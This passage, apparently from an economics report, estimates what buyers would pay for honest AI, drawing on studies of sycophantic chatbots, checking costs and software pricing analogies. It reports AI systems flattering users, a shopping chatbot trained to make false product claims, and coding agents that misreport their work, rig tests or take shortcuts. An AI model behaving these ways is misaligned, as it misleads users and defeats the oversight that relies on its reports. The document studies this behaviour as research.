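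Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral version by having the model write a reply and then remove anything that validated or affirmed the user. This version was less affirming than the GPT-4o available at the time, so their experiment does not show whether people would choose the sycophantic version over an ordinary one.

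How much users want an AI to agree with them probably also depends on the topic. A person who has quarrelled with a friend may want comfort, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were more eager to consult the chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. Their estimate of demand averages over all thirty tasks, so participants could have preferred sycophancy on the moral tasks without the average showing it. The tax example is the better guide for a company that buys AI to write code or prepare accounts.

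The experiments also differed in what participants compared. Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments saw and rated only one kind of reply, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants tried all three versions before choosing. Conlon and Schwardmann offered participants a choice between the chatbot they had just used and an unknown one. A cautious person might keep a chatbot they found mediocre for fear of getting a worse one, which would make demand less sensitive to how the chatbot behaved.

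Finally, people can say they would return to a chatbot without having to do so. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a small reason to answer truthfully by carrying out one of the choices for 1% of them, but that choice affected only another short conversation. In many of the tasks, participants also earned more for better decisions, so bad advice could cost them money. People who otherwise enjoy flattery may want less of it when they are paid to be right.

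### Why $0.43 a week is not the price of sycophancy

*PRISM-X* asked 530 people from 52 countries the most they would pay, up to $10, for a week's subscription to each of four AI assistants. The participants, who had rated AI answers two years earlier, first talked to the four unlabelled assistants side by side. All four were based on Meta's Llama models. One was an ordinary version. The researchers had trained a second on ratings pooled from many people, and a third in a way that also adapted to each participant's own earlier ratings. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions.

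Compared with the ordinary version, people bid $0.43 a week more for the version trained on their own ratings and $0.33 more for the one trained on pooled ratings. They bid $0.22 less for the version that had only a description of them.

The two trained versions scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. But their answers were also longer and more specific, and they behaved more like a friend than a tool. Length alone could have had a large effect, since each extra 100 characters in an assistant's first reply multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by 1.57.

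The study's other results allow a rough estimate of how much of the $0.43 came from sycophancy. Participants rated their conversations from 0 to 100, and the version trained on their own ratings scored 5.78 points higher than the ordinary one. A regression that held length and the other measured traits constant associated each point of sycophancy with 2.25 more rating points. Sycophancy therefore accounts for

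0.50 × 2.25 = 1.1 rating points,

or about a fifth of the gain. If every rating point is worth the same amount of money, that fifth is worth about $0.08 a week. The same calculation for the other traits gives:

| Trait | Increase after training | Rating points per unit | Share of the rating gain | Share of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific answers | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 points | $0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 points | $0.08 |
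| Acting like a friend | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 points | $0.05 |
| Everything else, including length | | | 1.7 points | $0.13 |

The $0.08 estimate depends on strong assumptions. Nobody varied sycophancy separately from the other traits, so the 2.25 is a correlation and may not measure the effect of sycophancy. For example, someone who describes a recent success may get more praise from the assistant and also be in a better mood when rating it. The 0.50 increase is an average for both trained versions, but using their average rating and bid too gives the same $0.08. An AI model scored the traits, and the bids were hypothetical.

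The statistical error is small by comparison. The 95% interval for the 2.25 would put the result between about $0.07 and $0.10, but that range does not account for errors in these assumptions.

The study also suggests that how much people talk to an assistant is a poor guide to whether they would pay for it. The assistant a person rated highest was also the one they bid most for in 72% of cases. It was the one they approached first or wrote to most in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four.

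### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

Participants in all these studies, and users in OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, judged the assistants without first learning whether they had been misled. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People in another study saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Some of the apparent demand for sycophancy may therefore come from people who want honesty and think they are getting it.

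*RLHS* (2025) compared two ways of training a Llama chatbot to advise shoppers. The researchers trained one version on feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other on feedback that also took account of a simulated outcome, such as whether the product did what the shopper needed. The first version learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. The second was more likely to say when a product lacked a feature.

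The study then gave 200 people an imaginary shopping task with requirements to meet. Each person asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the experience. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirements. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
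|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the truth | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the truth | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the more honest chatbot more than a point higher in the second ratings, though they had not favoured it in the first. People who bought nothing received no new information, so the gap may have been larger among buyers. The change in ratings cannot be converted into a price because the purchases were imaginary.

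People do not necessarily learn whether an AI assistant is accurate by using it for longer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI that argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no reliable difference. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants.

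A free trial would therefore do little to help an honest developer unless customers could check the AI's answers. It might even help a dishonest rival whose AI flatters customers.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment to measure more precisely the effect of knowing the truth. They planned to have 800 American adults answer 30 multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answer to each question after giving their own, and rate the AI's answer from zero to five stars. Half the participants would get questions on English and mathematics, and the other half would get questions about the characteristics of American social groups, on which people often hold mistaken beliefs. Half would see the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and half only afterwards.

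The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance, with AI help, and would randomly vary whether the answer was correct and whether it agreed with the participant. They could then compare ratings of two wrong answers, one that agrees with the participant and one that doesn't. Neither answer is useful, so if people who know the truth still give more stars to the one that agrees with them, they must like agreement for its own sake.

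Ratings given before the truth cannot show this, because agreement also makes an answer seem more likely to be right. Suppose that someone who knows the truth would give these ratings:

| AI's answer | Agrees with the participant | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.5 stars | 4 stars |
| Wrong | 1.5 stars | 1 star |

This person values agreement at half a star and correctness at three stars. Before learning the truth, they are 70% sure of their own answer and give a disagreeing AI a 20% chance of being right. They would rate an agreeing answer at 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.6 stars and a disagreeing one at 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 stars. Only half a star of this two-star gap comes from liking agreement, and the other one and a half come from wanting the right answer and overestimating the chance that their own answer is right.

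The design also gives participants a reason to rate carefully. It borrows a method from hiring research, in which employers rate invented CVs knowing that researchers will use the ratings to match the employers with real candidates. In this experiment, the researchers use the ratings to learn what kind of answers each participant wants from an AI assistant, then ask how much the participant would pay for access to an AI that fits their ratings.

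That payment would not by itself be a price for honesty, because a person who rewards agreement rather than correctness would be paying for a sycophantic AI. The registered plan also combines the payments of people who rated before and after learning the truth. A direct test would be to offer the same person two assistants, one fitted to ratings made before learning the truth and one fitted to ratings made after, and ask how much more they would pay for the second.

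In the other main comparison, when participants are wrong, the AI agrees with them 45% of the time in one group and 25% in another. The AI is correct about equally often in those cases (44% and 47%), so the groups differ almost entirely in how often it agrees. The experiment can therefore test whether a more agreeable AI leads people to overestimate how well they will do on ten final questions.

Caprini and colleagues planned to collect the answers in May 2026 but do not appear to have published results. In their registration, they report that the smallest effect in a pilot was 0.62 standard deviations, but they do not give its direction. The full study could detect an effect as small as 0.14, so even a finding of no difference would be informative.

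### From sycophancy to honest reports of work

Avoiding sycophancy is only one part of honesty, and buyers may value the other parts very differently. People can enjoy flattery even when they suspect it is undeserved. But if an agent falsely claims to have reviewed every file, the user's relief lasts only until the missed defect appears. The same person could happily pay for an assistant that praises their poetry and for a coding agent that never overstates its work.

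The amounts could also differ greatly. The *PRISM-X* estimate of $0.08 a week comes to about $0.36 a month, whereas the software firm in the first example would save $200 a month with an agent that admitted its failures. Neither figure can be used to estimate the other, because the first is an individual's payment for a little more agreement in conversation and the second is a company's saving on repairs.

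None of these experiments measures what people would pay to avoid reward hacking. The assistants gave advice, feedback or conversation, and participants did not rely on them for work that had to pass a test. Researchers could use the same method with two versions of a coding agent, one of which rigs tests when it gets stuck. They would have to let participants use the code long enough to discover the faults, or tell them about the faults before asking what each version was worth.

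## What users spend on checking AI work

Buyers who can't find an honest agent can still spend time and money to limit the damage a dishonest one does. A software team might read every change before accepting it, rerun the tests itself, or use a second tool to review the first one's work. Economists call this defensive spending and have long used it to value things that nobody sells directly. For example, a household can't buy cleaner air for its street, but it can buy air filters, and the amount it would save on filters if the air improved helps to show what clean air is worth to it. Similarly, the amount a team would save on checking if its agent became more honest helps to show what honesty is worth to the team.

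### When savings on checking set a minimum

Suppose an agent hides eight failures a month, and each one that the team misses costs $40. Some tasks are easier to check than others, so checking a quarter of them costs $20 a month and checking half costs $70. The team checks half the tasks, catching four failures and missing four, for a total cost of $70 + 4 × $40 = $230. A new version of the agent then hides only four failures a month. The team cuts its checking to a quarter of the tasks and misses three failures, for a total cost of $20 + 3 × $40 = $140. The team saves $90 a month, so it would pay up to that much for the new version.

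The $50 fall in the team's checking budget understates the value of the new version, because the team also used the improvement to let fewer failures through. Bartik (1988), in *Evaluating the benefits of non-marginal reductions in pollution*, dealt with this problem by holding the level of protection constant. With the new version, the team could have stopped checking altogether and still missed only four failures, as before, which would have saved $70. This is a lower bound on the team's willingness to pay, because it would only choose something else if it liked that at least as much.

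Bartik also derived an upper bound, which uses the new level of protection instead of the old one. If the team using the old version would have had to spend $115 on checking to miss only three failures, the upper bound is $115 − $20 = $95. For either bound, the economist needs to know what checking costs, but not how much the team loses from a hidden failure.

Spending on checking is a valid lower bound on what a team would pay for honesty only if checking does nothing else the team wants. A code reviewer looking for false reports also catches honest mistakes and learns how the new code works, so a team with a perfectly honest agent would still review its code. Counting the whole review budget as spending on honesty could therefore greatly overstate what the team would pay for it.

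Rules about checking can also make the time an honest tool saves a poor guide to what users would pay for it. Courts have fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases invented by AI, so a careful lawyer checks every citation whatever tool produced it. An honest tool would save this lawyer little checking time, but the lawyer might still pay a lot for one, because each invented case means redoing part of an argument.

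Teams may also check less because they have run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, and did so in ten months with heavy use of AI. The load on each reviewer also doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. An economist could easily mistake this for growing trust in the agents. The company did not undo or repair changes more often than before. Reviewers may have been right to spend less time on each change, or some problems may not have surfaced yet.

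### How much time people spend checking

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides the best measured figure. Screen recordings of 44 pieces of work showed that developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Recordings are more reliable than recollection, since people in METR's early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026).

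In Appfire's survey *68% spend 4+ hours a week correcting AI’s output*, 68% of teams reported spending at least four hours a week reviewing or correcting AI output. There is reason to be cautious about surveys like this, partly because Appfire sells software to such teams. The survey also counts teams rather than people, and four hours is a much smaller burden for a team of twenty than for a team of two.

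The 9% figure is old, and people work differently with agents that run on their own for long periods. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot in March 2026. They sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests they passed and how well they understood the result. The average share of time spent watching the agent work ranged from 11% to 38% across the groups, two of which had only one member. Some of that time was probably just waiting. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests from the command line. Asking the agent takes little effort, but the developer then has to trust its answer.

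Measured time is harder to interpret when developers use several agents at once, because they can review one agent's work while another is still running. METR (2026) considers its newer measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who work this way.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that in an experiment at Meta in late 2024, reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at each code change when they could see patches an AI had written in response to their comments. They felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as their colleague's code. The increase disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view.

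Developers seem to check an agent's code more than what the agent says about it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the changes line by line, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Those logs are often the quickest way to find out whether an agent really ran the tests. Reviewers seem to rely less on an agent's word that its code works than on a person's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took. Running the code themselves ranked about one place higher when an AI had written it, though a change in rank cannot be converted into hours.

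There is less evidence on consumers. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which about 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other websites. To estimate the cost of this checking, a researcher would also need to know how long each check took.

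### An example for a team of ten

Suppose ten developers each work 40 hours a week and use AI throughout. The table estimates what the team would save if its agents made half as many false claims of success.

| Step | Amount per week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output | 36 hours | 9% of 400 hours, from METR's recordings |
| Cost of that time | $2,160 | $60 an hour, assumed |
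| Part due to distrust of the agents' reports | $497 | 23%, a rough proxy |
| Saving if false reports fall by half | $248 | Half of the previous row, assumed |

The saving is about $108 a month for each developer. If the $60 hourly rate is wrong, the saving changes in proportion. METR paid the developers in its studies $150 an hour at first and later $50. At those rates, checking would cost $621 and $207 a week.

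The 23% is the weakest of the sourced numbers. Tang and colleagues found that 22.58% of the episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent involved a misreported result, and that this share was growing. But it may differ from the share of checking time that people spend because of false reports, which nobody appears to have measured directly. If that share of time were 10%, the team would save $108 a week, and if it were 40%, $432. A researcher could narrow this range by asking developers after each check what they would have skipped if they had fully trusted the report.

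Halving the number of false reports may not halve the checking, either. Suppose the team checks reports at random and each check is reliable. A team that now checks two-thirds of reports could check one-third and let through no more false ones than before, which is the saving in the table. A team that checks 80% could go down only to 60%, and one that checks everything would have to continue doing so to catch every false report.

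*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents on long programming projects, and its results suggest that careful teams would have to keep checking a lot of the agents' work. The agents gave clean reports, which called a step complete and named no shortcomings, for 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed. If half of all steps pass, only 58% of the steps with clean reports are right. Halving the number of false clean reports would raise this only to 74%.

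Another estimate of the cost starts from false reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 37% of 435 reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. After a user challenged such a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. If the developer waits for the agent, the wait costs about $13 in developer time at $60 an hour. The agent's output would add about 60 cents at $50 per million tokens.

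A team that received 100 reports a week and challenged every report that contained a false claim would therefore spend about $470 a week sorting them out, and would save about $235 if half as many reports contained one. The $235 is close to $248 partly by luck. Teams don't challenge every false claim, and half of the cases took less than 5.6 minutes, but the 12.7 minutes leave out the time users spent reading and thinking before they replied.

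### What firms pay others to check

Prices for automated code review are public. Anthropic's Code Review, which launched in March 2026, uses several AI agents to look for problems in a pull request, the bundle of changes a developer submits for approval. A typical review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*. A rival, CodeAnt AI, advertises unlimited reviews for $24 per user per month. Since June 2026, GitHub's Copilot has charged separately for the tokens used in a review and the computing that runs it, according to Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*.

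Such different prices for similar services suggest that buyers are paying for much more than protection from false reports. The tools also look for ordinary bugs and security holes, and save reviewers time. In the first example, an agent hid failures in 5% of tasks, and each hidden failure cost $40, an average of $2 per task. A $20 review that caught every hidden failure would be worth buying for that alone only if each failure cost the firm at least $400.

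Records of which changes firms pay to have reviewed would be more useful than the price of a review. Anthropic lets customers choose, for each project, whether to have every update reviewed or only the ones they ask for. If a team regularly paid $20 to have an agent's change reviewed but didn't pay for reviews of similar changes by its own staff, a researcher could infer that it expected more problems from the agents, though some of those problems would be honest mistakes rather than dishonesty or reward hacking.

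A firm can also agree to pay only for completed work. Intercom launched its customer service agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolved. If the agent resolves 65% of conversations, the buyer pays an average of about $0.64 per attempt. A buyer who chose this over a flat price of $0.60 per attempt would be spending about four cents more to avoid the risk of being charged for failures, whether or not the agent admitted them.

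This protection depends on how success is defined. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Some of the customers who left may have given up. If the seller trained its agent to maximise resolutions under this definition, it could be paid for reward hacking.

Insurance covers a wider range of losses. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for business losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected, including legal claims from customers. The premium pays for protection against inaccurate answers as well as dishonest ones, and for the insurer's costs. A discount for using a more honest agent would be the most informative price, if the insurer had good evidence of how much that agent reduced claims. Unlike the warranties above, a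 policy from an independent insurer does not show that the developer is confident in its own agent.

Legal research tools come closer to selling honesty as a feature. LexisNexis, for example, advertised linked citations free of hallucinations. In 2024 Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested several of these tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

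All three systems are old, and current tools may be very different. But the test shows that a study of prices would need error rates measured by someone other than the seller. It would also need to subtract the value of everything else in the subscription, because law firms that pay for these tools also get large databases of cases and commentary, which they would want even if a general-purpose chatbot never invented anything.

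### Paying for a detector that did not help

People may also spend on checking because they mistakenly believe it works. Fu and Hanaki tested this in January 2025 with 158 students at two Japanese universities. The students read 22 news articles and estimated what percentage of each one an AI had written. They made a first estimate after 30 seconds, then had up to two minutes to reread the article and revise their estimate. For this second reading, half the students could bid for a chat with an AI detector based on GPT-4o, and the other half could bid for a chat with another participant.

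Each student bid up to 500 yen for help, once before the first 11 articles and once before the rest. As in Ding's method for choice surveys, the computer drew a random price for each article, and students generally got help at that price if they had bid at least that much.

| AI that wrote the text | Help on offer | First bid | Second bid | Accuracy of final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AI detector | 202 yen | 213 yen | 76.3% |
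| GPT-2 | Another participant | 87 yen | 76 yen | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | AI detector | 207 yen | 244 yen | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | Another participant | 110 yen | 92 yen | 70.0% |

Students bid about twice as much for help from the detector as for help from another person, but the detector did not make them more accurate. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error in percentage points, across all articles, with and without help. On text by GPT-4o, both groups would have been more accurate if they had answered "50%" every time, which would have scored 72.5%.

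Before making the second bid, students saw how much their estimates had improved with and without help. Those who could buy the detector were more likely to raise their bids than those who could buy a chat with another student, but the overall change in bids was not statistically significant.

Fu and Hanaki also calculated what the students could expect to earn if they had to pay their full bids. Someone who valued the help correctly would earn the same with or without it, but the students would have earned 278 to 310 yen less on articles with the detector than on articles where they worked alone. With help from another participant, they would have earned 156 to 225 yen less, so they overvalued that help too, but by less.

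Some students may have preferred the detector because they did not want to chat with a stranger, so misplaced trust may not explain the whole difference in bids. Even so, the bids were a very poor measure of the value of better detection. The same could be true of what users pay for a popular code review tool.

To avoid this mistake, researchers need to know how well a tool detects false reports as well as what people pay for it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* reports detection rates for two methods based on GPT-6 Astra. The model caught 60% of unfaithful claims when it was simply asked to find them in a report, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A version that checked the agent's records for specific kinds of false claim caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. If tools like the second become cheap, they will limit what anyone would pay for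 an honest agent.

### Hacks that people suspect and hacks that they don't

This method may come closest to pricing reward hacking, because some precautions guard against little else. A team can block its agent from editing the test files, or rerun the original tests on a clean copy of the code. It would hardly need these precautions if the agent made honest mistakes but never tampered with tests. Suppose they take two hours a month, which costs $120 at $60 an hour. If dropping them had no other downside, the team would pay at least $120 a month for an agent that never tampered with tests.

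Tests that the agent never sees catch honest misunderstandings of the instructions as well as reward hacks. According to *Multi-step SWE*, an agent's own tests reflect its reading of the instructions, so they confirm any misreading. Only part of the cost of hidden tests is therefore spending to guard against reward hacking.

A researcher could learn more by studying how teams respond when a developer publishes a new reward-hacking rate for a model they already use. The model has not changed, so any extra spending on guarding the tests would be a response to the published rate. Teams that had already noticed the hacking would respond less.

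Some teams may be checking for something that rarely happens. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small programming jobs that each had a tempting shortcut. Most never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut in any of their 12 runs. However, an agent that does this 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of never doing it in 12 runs, so a cautious team could reasonably keep checking.

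The method fails completely for hacks that nobody suspects. The fast database that had stopped storing data passed all its tests, so its users had no reason to pay for extra checks. A team that spends nothing on checking may have either an honest agent or a dishonest one that it trusts.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people miss such problems. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The defects were not reward hacks, but a hack that passes the checks would look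 much the same to a reviewer.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A researcher who used checking time to measure the harm from defects would therefore wrongly conclude that the missed defects did less harm.

Users also seem to check more carefully right after they have seen a failure. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the checks had visibly failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if teams behave the same way, they will spend more on checking after an obvious failure and then cut back, even though the agent is no more honest than before.

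A researcher could estimate the cost of undetected hacks by thoroughly auditing a random sample of work that a team has already accepted. If the audit implied that the team was missing three hacks a month at $40 each, the team would be losing $120 a month on top of what it spends on checking.

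## What buyers of other software pay for security, privacy and support

A person can try out a spreadsheet's menus before buying it, but the owner of a smart speaker may never learn whether its maker sells their data. Privacy is then a credence attribute, a quality buyers cannot check even after purchase, as an agent's honesty often is. We can't work out what honesty in AI is worth from prices in older software markets, but we can get some idea of when people pay extra for a quality they cannot check, and how much.

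### Spreadsheets and the features in the catalogue

Gandal (1994), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Spreadsheets and an Empirical Test for Network Externalities*, regressed spreadsheet prices on program features, as a researcher might do with AI list prices. He used 91 observations of programs sold between 1986 and 1991, when Lotus 1-2-3 dominated the market. In his preferred regression, a program that could exchange files with Lotus cost 93% more (0.66 in logs) than an otherwise similar one that could not. Links to outside databases added 77% to the price, and the Lotus brand added 58%.

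Shops often sold these programs well below the list price. Gandal found discounted prices for only 25 of the observations, but the average discount was similar for expensive programs (40%) and cheap ones (42%). Even if shops had taken 50% off every compatible program and only 30% off the others, the compatible ones would still have cost 38% more. A researcher could also test AI price differences against assumed discounts, since large customers' actual discounts are usually confidential.

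Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, studied software prices from 1987 to 1992. Programs that used Lotus's menu layout cost 46% more on average, and a program with 1% more users cost 0.75% more. People may have paid more for popular programs because they could share files and get help from colleagues. But buyers who couldn't test a program thoroughly may have taken its popularity as a sign that it worked, in which case they were paying partly for reliability. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer warn that their estimates varied with the sample and the form of the equation.

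Neither study gives a separate price for reliability. Gandal used annual reports that listed whether each program had certain features, and left out magazine ratings because they were subjective and covered only five or six programs at a time. These data could not distinguish a spreadsheet that occasionally miscalculated a total from one that never did. Any extra payment for reliability would mostly have been counted in the brand premium, along with the effects of advertising and habit.

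In an earlier version of Brynjolfsson and Kemerer's study (1993), Lotus products earned a brand premium of $272 on DOS, the main operating system for IBM-compatible computers, but only $65 on other systems. If buyers had mainly been paying for Lotus's reputation for careful work, the two premiums should have been closer, unless Lotus's products for other systems were worse.

File compatibility is a weak analogy for honesty, because buyers could check compatibility before paying. But Gandal's data had a problem that a study of AI prices would share if the most honest models were also the most capable. From 1989 to 1991, every incompatible program cost between $39 and $60, while the compatible ones cost between $60 and $695. Compatible programs also tended to have better graphs and larger worksheets, so the regression had few otherwise similar programs from those years to compare.

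### Paying a more private shop

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, tested whether people would pay for privacy, which they could not check themselves. Participants in Pittsburgh bought a pack of batteries and a sex toy from real online shops with their own credit cards. They received $45 and kept whatever they did not spend. All used a search engine that listed the shops and their prices. One group also saw a privacy rating of up to four green boxes for each shop. Another group saw the same boxes but believed they rated the website's accessibility to people with impaired vision.

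| Average price paid | No ratings | Accessibility ratings | Privacy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | $14.64 | $14.69 | $15.23 |
| Sex toy | $15.26 | $15.30 | $15.88 |

People who saw privacy ratings paid about 4% more than people who saw none. Accessibility ratings had no significant effect, so the privacy ratings did not raise spending merely by making some shops look better.

INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) reports that, in the version of the study published that year, 47.4% of participants who saw privacy ratings bought batteries from a shop with a high rating, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no ratings. For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3% and 0%. Fewer people may have paid for privacy when buying the sex toy because the premium was higher. In the 2007 version, the most private shops charged 7% to 10% more for it, compared with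 3% to 5% more for batteries.

The 4% premium is a poor estimate of the most people would have paid, because a participant willing to pay $10 extra for privacy could still buy it for about $1.50 or less. The study also excluded the eighth of applicants who were least worried about privacy, and the 2007 version used only 48 complete responses. The cheapest shop always came first in the list, so some people who saw no ratings may have just clicked on the first result.

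Participants made real purchases of a quality they could not observe, so the experiment is one of the closer parallels to paying for honesty. However, the ratings were based on the shops' published privacy policies, and participants could not tell whether a shop followed its policy. An honesty rating based on a developer's own promises would have the same weakness.

### Free apps and cheap privacy

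*When Private Information Settles the Bill* (Kummer and Schulte, 2016) examined about 300,000 Android apps. Before installing an app, users saw a list of what it could access, such as their location or text messages. Among paid apps, those with access to sensitive data cost about 13% more than those without. Taken literally, this would mean people pay extra to give up their privacy.

Following the same apps over five months gave the opposite result. An app's price was about 10% lower when it asked for sensitive access than when it did not. Apps that use a person's location or contacts often have more features, so the first comparison probably mixed the value of those features with the effect of the access. The second comparison controlled for fixed differences between apps, but it relied on the 1,510 apps whose prices changed.

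Kummer and Schulte also found 496 pairs of free and paid versions of the same app with no stated difference in functions, apart from advertisements in some free versions. The free version requested more sensitive access than the paid one in 191 pairs, the same amount in 304, and less in one. These pairs are much better matched than any two AI models on sale, but there were too few of them to measure precisely how sensitive access affects installations. The estimated effect ranged from a 37% fall to a 31% rise.

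On average, the free versions had about 100 times as many installations as the paid ones, which cost only €1.18. Most paid versions had no less access to users' data than the free ones, and many people may have wanted only to try the app, so the difference in installations does not show that 99% of people valued privacy at less than €1.18.

People who pay for privacy may not get it. *The Price is (not) Right* (Han, Reyes and colleagues, 2019) compared 5,877 pairs of free and paid apps and surveyed 1,000 people. They expected paid apps to have better privacy and security, but in the vast majority of pairs, both versions had the same access to sensitive data. In about a third of pairs, both also sent the same data to the same kinds of recipients. Han and colleagues call the measurable privacy benefits of paid apps "tenuous at best". An economist who used the price of a paid app to measure the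 value of privacy would therefore partly be measuring the mistaken belief that paid apps are more private.

Other evidence suggests that people will give up privacy for very little. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied MIT students who chose online wallets to hold Bitcoin. The experiment covered 3,108 undergraduates, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Students who said they cared about privacy often gave up personal data for convenience or a small reward. For example, many shared their friends' email addresses for a pizza.

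Much of the privacy lost in that exchange was the friends', so we can't infer from the pizza how much they valued it. In an updated version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), Athey and colleagues report that reassuring but irrelevant information could also lead students to give up data. A vague statement that a developer "values honesty" might similarly lead users to check an agent's work less, even if the agent was no more honest.

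### Security labels on smart devices

*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) used a method between a hypothetical survey and a real purchase. The researchers told 180 participants that a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector would soon go on sale. Participants chose between pairs of discount coupons, such as $35 off a device with no security updates or $20 off one with automatic updates. Someone who chose the second gave up $15 for the updates. The researchers said they would carry out one choice picked at random, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. No such device was actually for sale, and everyone received $10.

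In the second part of the study, 50 people compared speakers with complete security and privacy labels. The best label included automatic updates, strong access controls and no sharing of data with third parties. The worst label was for a device with no updates or access controls, whose maker shared data with third parties.

| Choice | Extra payment | Share of the $60 price |
|---|---|---|
| Best label instead of worst label | $38.36 | 64% |
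| Best label instead of no label | $33.63 | 56% |
| No label instead of worst label | $22.83 | 38% |

If people had a fixed value for each device, the last two amounts would add up to the first, but they total $56.46. One reason may be that the choices capped the premium at $45. People may also have reacted strongly to whichever difference they were shown. A survey about honesty could produce the same inconsistency, so it would help to compare an honest agent with both a dishonest one and one whose record is unknown.

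The participants preferred an unlabelled device to one with a bad label because they assumed the unlabelled device was about as secure as others on the market. The maker of an insecure device could therefore have charged about $23 more by leaving off the label. Emami-Naeini recommends mandatory labels for this reason in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023).

The premiums are also large compared with what people have said in hypothetical interviews. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants said they would pay 10% to 30% of a device's price to get security and privacy information before buying. But that study asked about paying for the information, while the experiment asked people to pay for a device that the information showed to be safer. The experiment also included only people interested in buying the device, and the 50 who compared complete labels had to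 correctly answer questions about what the labels meant.

Understanding the labels affected how much people would pay. In the first part of the study, which tested one improvement at a time, participants who correctly defined both options would pay about $4 more for the better one than those who defined neither correctly. Participants also valued several improvements together at less than the sum of their separate values. A developer that added the premium for truthful reports to the premium for leaving tests alone could therefore overestimate what customers would pay for both.

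*IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) compared actual sales at a large Dutch online shop with security and privacy ratings from a consumer association's tests of cameras, printers, speakers and watches. Among devices with the same price, overall rating and customer reviews, those rated 1.5 points higher for security and privacy on a ten-point scale sold 56% more.

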